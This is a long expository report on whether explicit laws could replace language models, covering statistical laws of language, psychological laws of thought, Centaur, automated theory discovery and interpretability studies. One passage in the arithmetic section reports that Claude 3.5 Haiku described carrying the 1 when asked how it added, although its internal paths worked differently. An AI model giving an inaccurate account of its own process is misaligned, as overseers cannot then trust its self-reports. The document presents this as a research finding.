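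Real languages fit this quite well. Futrell and Hahn compared the words of 61 languages with versions whose sounds they had scrambled, and the real words had lower predictive information in every language. Noun endings in five languages also had lower predictive information than most scrambled alternatives, though the effect was weak in Latin, whose endings often combine several meanings in one form. For phrases like "the three cute cats", word orders with lower predictive information tend to be more common worldwide (correlation −0.69).

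This gives a reason for the regularity that Wolfram inferred from ChatGPT's success. Futrell and Hahn argue that language models do well partly because language makes next-token prediction relatively easy. Their theory also fits the earlier finding that networks learn languages more easily when the clues useful for prediction are nearby. But it covers only single utterances, and Hilberg's hypothesis implies that predictive information grows without limit over whole documents. The theory and the hypothesis are compatible if grammar keeps the clues within a sentence close together while the story, topic and facts keep adding distant ones.

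### What the laws leave out

One can reasonably doubt, as the psychologist George Miller did, that a Zipf curve reveals anything about language (*Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, 2014). A monkey typing at random would also produce one, if whatever falls between two spaces counts as a word. If each of the 26 letters has a probability of 0.03 and the space bar has 0.22, every additional letter makes a particular word about 33 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of that length. Frequency therefore falls slightly faster than rank rises, which gives a staircase version of Zipf's law with an exponent $z$ of about 1.08. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) shows that the exponent stays close to 1 for a very wide range of letter probabilities.

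The monkey is a poor model of English in other ways. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), real words of the same length differ greatly in frequency, whereas the monkey types "the" and "thq" equally often. *Information content versus word length in natural language* (2013) adds that languages leave many short, pronounceable words unused. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015) notes that random typing can't produce homophones, words with the same form but different meanings.

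Efficiency could still explain Zipf's law, even though random typing also produces it. Benoit Mandelbrot derived the law in the 1950s by minimizing the effort of transmitting information, and *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) shows that random typing is an optimal code, since its shortest words are also its most frequent. So many different processes lead to Zipf's law that we can't identify which one produced it from the curve alone.

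Hilberg's hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way. The monkey's text does not satisfy it at all, because the earlier letters contain no information about the later ones. The Santa Fe process does satisfy it, but its texts are only lists of random facts, so a text can follow both laws and still be nothing like English.

The more serious objection is that neither Zipf's law nor the newer laws specify which sentence to write. If someone replaced each distinct word in WikiText with its own code number, every correlation and entropy would stay the same, and so would the predicted exponent of 0.141. The formula therefore contains nothing that distinguishes "cat" from "theory".

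The reply is that predicting the course of learning is a different kind of explanatory success. A formula that gives a learning curve from two measurements of a text would explain why more data helps and why each improvement takes more data than the last. I think this reply is right, but it doesn't support replacing neural networks. Wolfram wanted laws that could do the network's task, whereas these laws describe how quickly the network learns it.

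These laws can still help to judge a proposed replacement for neural networks, because they describe properties that its output should have. Even the output of advanced networks sometimes lacks these properties. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) compared human texts with texts by OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, using two exponents based on repeated sequences. The exponents for human writing stayed about the same across datasets, while those for the models rose with model size, and GPT-5's were well above the human values.

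Hilberg's hypothesis also suggests what a set of explicit laws would have to include. As Lufkin and colleagues explain, the physicist William Bialek and his co-workers argued that if predictive information grows as a power of text length, no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can fully describe the source. This limit applies to neural networks as much as to explicit rules. But the rule of the Santa Fe process takes only two sentences to state, and all of the process's endless complexity is in its list of facts. The laws of language could also be short even if Hilberg was right, as long as something else supplies the facts.

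## Which laws of thought have been proposed, and can networks help to find them?

A replacement for a language model would have to decide what to say as well as how to say it, and that takes thought. Psychologists have proposed mathematical laws of thought. Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science at Princeton University, traces the search for these laws in his February 2026 book *The Laws of Thought*. According to American Scientist's review of the book, *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), he sees three mathematical frameworks in this history: rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability theory.

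### Three frameworks for one mind

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell turned the framework of rules and symbols into a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems by following the rules of formal logic. Its instructions were explicit enough for people to carry out by hand. Before the program ran on a computer, Simon gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students a card each with part of it written on it, and they worked through proofs by following the cards. Simon and Newell later proposed that a system of rules and symbols has everything that general intelligence requires.

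Supporters of neural networks assumed the opposite, that nobody can write the laws of thought down as rules. They thought the laws emerge as a network learns from experience. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, also from the 1950s, learned to classify images by adjusting its connections, and today's language models descend from this line of work.

Probability theory addresses a different question, namely what any mind should believe when the evidence is incomplete, regardless of what that mind is made of. Griffiths therefore regards the frameworks as complementary. The Transmitter's *Tom Griffiths describes how neural networks, logic and probability theory together explain cognition* summarizes his view that the three together are enough to explain how mind and brain work.

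In a pocket calculator, arithmetic specifies which answer is right, and the circuits produce it. Anyone who knows arithmetic can design different circuits to replace them. Whether laws of thought would likewise be enough to build a replacement for a neural network depends on how much they leave for the designer to fill in.

### Learning from three examples

Suppose a traveller visits a kennel of 50 dogs, 10 of which are terriers. Her guide, whose language she doesn't speak, points at a terrier and says "tolo". The word could mean "dog" or "terrier". Before hearing it, she would have thought "dog" ten times as likely, because people talk about dogs in general more often. Bayes' rule combines this prior belief with the evidence:

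$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')},$$

where $h$ is a possible meaning and $d$ is what the guide pointed at. If "tolo" means "dog" and the guide picks an example at random, the chance that he picks this particular animal is 1/50. If it means "terrier", the chance is 1/10. One example therefore multiplies the odds of "terrier" by five. That isn't enough to overcome odds of ten to one, and the probability of "terrier" is only 1/3.

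If his next two random picks are terriers too, the factor is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the probability of "terrier" rises to 125/135, or 93%. She can infer that poodles aren't tolos without being told, because three terriers in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word covered every dog. Psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain how children learn words from a few examples.

Bayes' rule fits on one line, but to use it the traveller also needed a list of possible meanings and a prior probability for each, which come from what she knows about dogs, guides and languages. Leibniz's calculus also didn't supply the knowledge needed to apply it.

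### Shepard's law of generalization

Roger Shepard's law, which Griffiths calls psychology's first universal law, is about how far an animal extends what it has learned to something new. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a green light will also peck at a slightly yellower one, though less often. Shepard showed in 1987 that the probability of generalizing from one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance between them:

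$$g(d)=e^{-kd}.$$

Here $k$ sets how fast the response fades. If the first unit of distance halves it, the second halves it again, to a quarter.

Shepard measured the distance $d$ on a map of "psychological space", in which things that the subject treats as similar are close together. He didn't use physical distance because equal steps in wavelength don't look equally different to a pigeon or a person. He worked out each map from the subject's responses, with a method that did not assume any particular curve. Much the same curve appeared for colours, shapes and speech sounds, and according to American Scientist, the law holds for humans, rats and pigeons.

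Shepard explained his law about behaviour as following, approximately, from a law about sensible inference. An animal that has found one edible berry doesn't know how wide the range of edible berries is. Averaged over ranges of many possible sizes, the chance that a second berry falls in the same range drops roughly exponentially the less it resembles the first. But the formula works only with a map, and researchers have to measure a new one for each kind of thing.

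### How people should reason and how they do

Unlike the traveller's calculation, which shows what she ought to believe, Shepard's curve describes what pigeons do. The two kinds of law often conflict. For example, a bet with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $80 gains $10 on average, so anyone who wants to maximize their average winnings should take it. Many people refuse, because losses matter more to them than gains. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is a set of descriptive laws about such choices. It also holds that people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes.

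A language model trained on human text would mainly learn the descriptive laws. If people usually turn down such bets, the model has to predict refusals. It would also learn the norms, but as things that people write about in textbooks and when they correct each other.

Later training shifts the balance towards correct reasoning, because developers reward correct and helpful answers. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a finding that such training makes models behave less like people, whatever their family or size. Laws that could replace a current chatbot would therefore have to cover both correct reasoning and human mistakes, along with some way to decide when a reply should follow the norm and when it should predict the mistake.

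### Using a network as a measuring device

People's choices are partly random, so someone who faces the same bet twice may choose differently. A theory that predicts 80% of choices could therefore be nearly as accurate as possible, or it could be missing a lot. To find out which, psychologists need to know how much of the behaviour any theory could predict.

A neural network can supply an estimate. Researchers train a flexible network on many human choices, test it on choices it hasn't seen, and treat its accuracy as a ceiling. Then they look for a short formula that comes close. If the network predicts some choices well and the formula doesn't, the formula is missing something. Looking for such cases is called scientific regret minimization. (The ceiling is only an estimate, because a better network might predict more.)

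Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, applied this to gambling. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. Classic theories give a gamble a value of the form

$$V=\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a payoff, $p_i$ is its probability, $u$ is how much the payoff feels worth, and $\pi$ is how heavily the probability weighs. In expected utility theory, $\pi(p)$ is just $p$. Instead of guessing the curves $u$ and $\pi$, the team had small networks learn them from the data. The results were still readable, because each was a single curve that anyone could plot. For comparison, the team trained a network with no such constraints, which took in both gambles and could combine the numbers in any way.

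| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The team's own proposal, the mixture of theories, has two utility curves, one of which weighs losses more heavily, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. The model blends them differently for different problems. If every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, it skips the curves and uses a fixed probability. The model closes about four-fifths of the gap between expected utility and the unconstrained network.

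The mixture isn't fully explicit, however, because two further networks take both gambles as input and determine how the curves are blended. Peterson and colleagues identified the features that best predicted the choice of utility curve (the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs vary), but could not give a formula for that choice.

They also found that theories by human researchers did better than the networks on small amounts of data but worse on large amounts. They suspect that psychological theories have stayed simple partly because psychologists had so little data, and they expect future theories to become more complex, which suggests that the laws of thought may not be short.

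### Centaur

Few experiments have 10,000 problems to train a network on. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, therefore built one network, Centaur, for any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

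On participants it had not seen, Centaur had a cross-entropy of 0.44, using natural logarithms, compared with an average of 0.56 for specialist models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. Centaur typically gave the option that people chose a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialist models. It beat them in all but one experiment. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, nearly as well as the specialist models. Ordinary text may contain a good deal of information about how people choose, although Llama could also infer each participant's habits from the earlier choices in the prompt.

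#### A formula that caught up

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to estimate how well a model could predict people's choices in one small experiment. Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, had rated each one positively. The researchers gave the choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, and it generated a possible rule in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

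The team scored models by the Akaike information criterion, which combines misfit with a penalty for adjustable parameters, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but that a more reliable expert had liked.

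So the team replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting and "take the best", a strategy that follows the most reliable expert who distinguishes the products. One way to write it is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[(1-s)+s\cdot 2^{-(i-1)}\right]x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if expert $i$ liked the product and 0 otherwise, expert 1 is the most reliable, and $s$ is the share that a participant gives to "take the best". Suppose only expert 1 likes product A, while experts 2 and 3 like product B. Then A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.25$s$, so a participant with $s$ above 0.8 will tend to choose A, and one with a lower $s$ will tend to choose B.

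The blend is one line of algebra, yet on this task it scored 71.7, level with Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights. But the team tested the formula on the same small experiment it came from, so it still needed a test on new people.

#### Is Centaur a good enough ruler?

Critics suspected that Centaur gets its scores through shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the task instructions in four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur did worse, but it still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models in all four. It also beat them in two of the four when the prompt contained only the earlier choices.

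Oh and Gobet tested this more widely, on 27 experiments and eight smaller models with the same kind of training. On their scale, 1 is a model's normal performance and 0 is guessing. Without instructions, the models kept 0.84. When the team also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases like "a shape", the score fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. So the instructions matter surprisingly little, but the models do rely on the content of each trial. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models make good ceilings for the kinds of experiment they trained on, and that nobody has validated them beyond these. (A model with only 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur.)

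*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection that is harder to answer. A model can predict people's choices well but behave differently from them when it makes its own. In one of the paper's tasks, option 1 pays off 80% of the time and option 2 pays off 20% of the time, until the odds switch after 50 trials. People notice and start choosing option 2. A model that nearly always repeats the previous choice will predict a person well, since it is wrong mainly around the switch. But when it makes its own choices, it keeps picking option 1. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted people's choices better than Llama, but in some runs where it made its own choices, it never adapted to the switch. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved like people when it made its own choices on another task, but Namazova and colleagues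 found clear differences from people on that task too.

A formula proposed as a law could reach the ceiling without behaving like a person, too. Anyone who proposes one should also let it play the game by itself and check whether it behaves like a person.

Other critics deny that Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system works as they do. An article in *Science* (2025) mentions critics who point out that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. These are good reasons not to call Centaur an explanation, but it can still serve as a measuring tool without explaining what it measures.

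### Letting language models look for the laws

In the product experiment, people still had to inspect the failures and think of a better formula. Computers can now do much of this. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote short programs to predict choices in a task where the subject learns which options bring rewards. A computer scored each program on real data, the language model rewrote the promising ones, and the process repeated. For each of three species, the resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best existing models.

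Several other groups use related methods. The programs in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* had to be simple as well as accurate. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* instead shrinks the network until people can understand it, and reports that networks with one to four units often predict choices as well as larger ones. Oh and Gobet mention GeCCo, a system whose readable programs matched or beat Centaur. A program can still fit well and be implausible, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes such searches for paying too little attention to a model's structure.

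We can catch bad theories by continuing to run new experiments. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built AutoCog, a system that does this without human help. Language models defend two rival theories, design an experiment for which the theories predict different results, recruit people online, and rewrite the theory that does worse. In a test on noiseless simulated choices, AutoCog recovered standard strategies almost exactly but had more trouble with strange ones, such as going against the majority of experts.

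The team then ran it on human participants, with the same kind of product choice that Binz and colleagues had studied. After five cycles and 250 participants, the prediction error of its best theory had fallen from 0.093 to 0.0097. One of the final theories weights each expert by a power of their reliability $v_i$:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i v_i^{\gamma}\,x_i.$$

With $\gamma=0$, every expert counts equally. With $\gamma=1$, experts count in proportion to their reliability, and with a large $\gamma$ the most reliable expert nearly always decides. Psychologists had treated these three strategies as rivals, but the theory makes them settings of one number, which differs from person to person. When experts gave scores instead of yes-or-no ratings, AutoCog also proposed that people become less sensitive to differences as the scores get higher. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed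 the theory's distinctive predictions, which is much better evidence than a good fit to old data.

### Programs for wrong answers

The puzzles in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are closer to what people usually mean by thinking than choosing between two products is. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the rules behind people's wrong answers.

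They start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small language for editing grids. They give a language model this program and a person's wrong answer, and it suggests changes to at most eight lines. They run the changed program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, to within two cells on larger grids. The model gets 15 attempts per answer.

In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. Many people instead made the rightmost shape red. The program gives the same answer if it is changed to select the rightmost shape. Running the changed program on the examples shows that this rule fits the first two but not the third.

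After discarding near misses and copied grids, the team found programs that explained 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. On one half of the puzzles, these programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The same procedure shortened the programs for correct answers by only 5%. About a fifth of the explained attempts fitted some of the examples but not all. People seem to settle for a simple rule that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

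Language models made similar mistakes. The team could explain 52–63% of the errors of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. When GPT-OSS-120B was allowed less reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell from 72% to 25% and its mistaken rules became simpler. But the puzzles that were hard for people were often not hard for the models.

These programs are explicit and quite detailed, and no person could have written thousands of them by hand. They are not yet laws, because a law of error would have to predict what someone will get wrong on a new puzzle, and the search starts from a wrong answer that someone has already given. Often two or more different programs explain the same mistake. The method also tends to miss rules that are more elaborate than the correct one, because it can only replace or remove lines. The principle that people prefer simpler rules is a start, but it doesn't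 predict which simpler rule someone will use.

### How far the laws reach

These results give Wolfram some support. On a few narrow tasks, explicit formulas and programs predict people about as well as a large network, and networks helped to find them. But these formulas and programs generalize poorly to other tasks. Binz and colleagues took a specialist model fitted to a game with two options and applied it to a similar game with three. It scored 0.98, compared with 0.42 for Centaur and 1.10 for guessing, where lower is better.

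Even when a network predicts the data accurately and a short law lies behind them, people may be unable to find that law. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, describe a buyer who takes a car if it has enough of the features that matter to them. The readable law is a list of those features and the number required. If the features can have any numerical weights, a computer can quickly find weights that fit the buyer's past choices. If each feature must either count or not count, as in the readable law, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast method for every case is likely to exist. This is a worst-case result, and the successful searches show that real cases can be easier.

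The formulas also take inputs that have already been interpreted. In the product task, $x_i$ is given as a 0 or a 1. A shopper who reads "it's fine, I suppose, if you never need to fold it" first has to work out whether the reviewer liked the product, and none of these laws covers that step.

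## Do trained networks contain rules and symbols?

The formula for the product task works only after someone has turned each review into a 0 or a 1. A language model has to convert the words into numbers itself. It represents them as vectors, lists of numbers that look nothing like the categories of a grammar or the letters in Boole's algebra. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that many of these vectors are nonetheless symbol structures, in coordinates that people can't read. If so, some of what Wolfram is looking for might already be inside the network, in a form that someone could extract.

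### How a vector can store word order

A network could store a phrase by adding the vectors of its words. Suppose "house" is (1, 2) and "boat" is (3, 1). Then "house boat" and "boat house" are both (4, 3), although one is a boat and the other is a building. Addition also can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", or 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position.

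One solution is to give every combination of word and position its own unrelated vector, so "house in first place" would have one and "house in second place" another. In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed a method that needs fewer vectors. In his tensor product representation, each word (a "filler") has one vector and each position (a "role") has another. Binding a filler to a role, written ⊗, means multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a small table. The sum of these tables represents the whole phrase.

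Let the role "first" be (2, 1) and the role "second" be (1, 1). "House boat" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes(2,1)+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes(1,1)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\5&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Boat house" gives a different table, with 7 and 4 in the top row and 4 and 3 in the bottom row. Two calculations recover the words from the earlier table, even though neither word is visible in its numbers (5 and 4 above 5 and 3). Subtracting the second column from the first gives (1, 2), which is "house". Doubling the second column and subtracting the first gives (3, 1), which is "boat". The same calculations recover the words from any two-word phrase stored this way.

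McCoy and colleagues add one more step, so that the full equation for a vector $E$ is

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector of the $i$th filler and $r_i$ is the vector of its role. $W$ is a grid of weights that turns the summed table into a vector of the right length, stretching and rotating it along the way, and $b$ is a constant. A network can easily undo the stretching and rotating. A person who looks at the resulting numbers sees no pattern.

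### Replacing a network's vectors with the equation

The team used a method called DISCOVER to find out whether real networks store things like this. The method is easiest to follow on a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half, the encoder, packs the list into a single vector, and the other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from it.

The researchers choose a set of roles, such as each letter's position counted from the left. A training program then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the equation's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. The researchers then give the decoder the equation's vectors for new lists, instead of the encoder's, and count how often it still writes the correct answer.

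With roles that count positions from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. The method failed when every letter had the same role, which removed all order from the equation. But the equation without order worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. So the method doesn't find structure everywhere, and the structure it finds depends on the network's task.

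The team then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. These have no single vector for a sentence, so the researchers used the vector at the full stop, which can contain information from all the words before it. They trained a separate decoder to write out the sentence from that vector alone. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the model's own vectors or the equation's.

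On more complex sentences, the decoder did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own, which it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 96% of the sentences from the equation's vectors but only 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors are a noisy version of a symbol structure, and that the equation removes the noise. They apply this result to an old argument in cognitive science between those who think symbols are at best a rough description of what a network does and those who think any network that handles language must have a symbol system built inside it. They prefer Smolensky's position in between, that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them.

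These experiments show what a decoder can extract from a language model's vectors, but the language model itself might ignore it. So the team ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. It covered six tasks in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** pick the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters".
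- **Code:** predict what a short Python function returns, for example one that reverses a list.
- **Language:** make an active sentence passive, put a past-tense sentence into the present, or turn a statement into a question.

This time the researchers replaced the model's own vectors in all 25 layers, for every part of the prompt that changed from one problem to the next. GPT-OSS then had to answer using the equation's vectors. Its accuracy hardly changed. The largest average drop was about 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. (By itself, the model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and over 96% on each of the other tasks.)

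The equation worked best with roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in list x", and when each token's vector also included all the earlier tokens. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" also includes "spy" and "helped".

### Editing a sentence inside the network

Because the equation is a sum, researchers can remove one part without changing the rest. For example, in "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the contribution of "clever" as the subject's adjective and add its contribution as the object's adjective. The network should then behave as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". If asked to make the sentence passive, it should write "The clever lawyer was helped by the doctor".

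The team tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input in 90.3% of cases. In one kind of edit, the model reads −2 + 3 × −4, and the team changes the 3 to an 8 inside the network, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective to another noun worked in 98% of cases, moving a prepositional phrase in 89%, and moving a whole relative clause in 96%, even though the last edit also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural.

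The researchers could often replace a word by editing only the vectors at that word, but to move it they also had to edit the vectors at later words. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word and spread the sentence's structure across many words.

Moving an adjective to a different noun also changes its place in the word order, so the edits could have been moving "clever" from second place to fifth without involving subjects and objects. The team checked this with pairs of sentences. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth. The same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" also takes it from fifth place to eighth, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other's sentences.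 In the present-tense task, each edit worked every time on its own sentences of this type and never on the other's.

In the last experiment, the researchers fitted the equation to examples in which certain words never appeared in certain roles, then tested it on examples in which they did. The network's own training had no such gaps. If the network stored "scientist as subject" as one indivisible unit, the equation could not work out that unit's vector from other uses of "scientist" and other subjects. It could only place the leftover words at random, and would be right half the time with two words and a sixth of the time with three.

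On the examples used to tune the method, each with two unfamiliar combinations, the equation scored between 94% and 100% on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, arithmetic, it scored 43%, which is worse than guessing.

### What the equation leaves to the network

The equation replaces the network's encoding of its input, but the network still does all the computation that uses that encoding. In 7 + −6 × 3, the equation records that 7 comes first, that the 6 is negative and that a multiplication sign comes before the 3. GPT-OSS then multiplies and adds. When the task is to make a sentence passive, the equation records which noun is the object, and the network uses that information to put the noun first. McCoy and colleagues compare their study to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

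People also supply much of the analysis. The sentences come from templates, so a program can label every word with its correct role before the fitting starts. For ordinary text, someone would need a parser such as the English Resource Grammar and a way to choose among the many analyses it allows.

The equation is short, but it contains many numbers. For GPT-OSS, each filler vector has 100 numbers and each role vector has 50, so their product has 5,000. $W$ turns these into the 2,880 numbers that the model uses, which takes 14.4 million weights for each of the 25 layers. By the definition at the start of this report, the equation's form is an explicit law, but most of its content is still weights.

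The result gives Wolfram only limited support because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, a simple program could perform every one of the tasks perfectly. People already know the explicit laws of arithmetic and list reversal. Nobody has yet shown that the same kind of equation works for most uses of language, where networks beat every known symbolic program.

A network with a tidy encoding also may not follow a general rule. A rule for forming passives applies to any noun, including one the speaker has just learned. But in a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks might build systematic vectors only for combinations that appeared in training. That would explain how the equation can generalize better than the network it describes.

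### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good way to see what a network does with its encoding, because the correct rule is short and well known. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes the 5, carries the 1 and adds the tens. Two research groups looked for a procedure like this inside language models, and neither found one.

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues located the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in several models, including two versions of Llama 3. Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers is in a certain range, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. No single neuron singles out 158, but more rules raise the probability of 158 than of any other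 answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general method for subtraction or a memorized table of answers.

Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another works only with the last digits and concludes that the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as a textbook would. (They traced these paths through a simplified copy of the network, which captures only part of what the original does.)

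Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a tidier account of how three mid-sized models add. In their account, the models place numbers along a helix, a line that winds round as it rises, and add two numbers by combining their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This is closer to a single method, though it may partly describe the same behaviour at a coarser scale, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number also responds to one angle.

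All of this is compatible with the symbols that McCoy and colleagues found, because a network can record the exact position of each number and still calculate with a collection of rough rules. The rough rules might explain why arithmetic was the exception in the test of new combinations, but McCoy and colleagues did not test that.

The arithmetic studies only partly support Wolfram's case. Each heuristic can be written in one line, so these networks do contain readable rules. But all the heuristics together make a longer and less reliable method than the one taught in primary schools. For arithmetic, mathematics provides a better law than we are likely to find by studying the network.

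#### Readable neurons

The optimists' case has become stronger since then. Researchers had long believed that most neurons were unreadable because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same one. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he re-examined an image model's neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face, so he thinks it detects pointed shapes. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

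His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as units with short descriptions and predictable behaviour. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

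But readable neurons don't provide a short explanation. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to predict almost as well. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises about twentyfold. In the Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also doubts that reading neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture, since they might do something quite different in combination.

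### What networks know about grammar

Grammar has no agreed textbook method to compare with a network's, so researchers have mostly tested whether models follow known regularities. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 such articles, which contain more than 3,000 results.

Many of the studies use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For example, a model should give "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself". On a standard English collection of such pairs, nearly all the models did better than guessing, and the best model matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories. Models were strongest on agreement, where the median score in every category was above 85%. They were weaker where grammar depends on meaning, and the median in most of those categories was below 75%. One such rule is that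 "ever" needs something like a negation, so it fits in "Nobody has ever complained" but not in "Everybody has ever complained".

Outside such collections, scores across 113 languages also depended on how much digital material each language has. Accuracy rose by nearly 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of language support.

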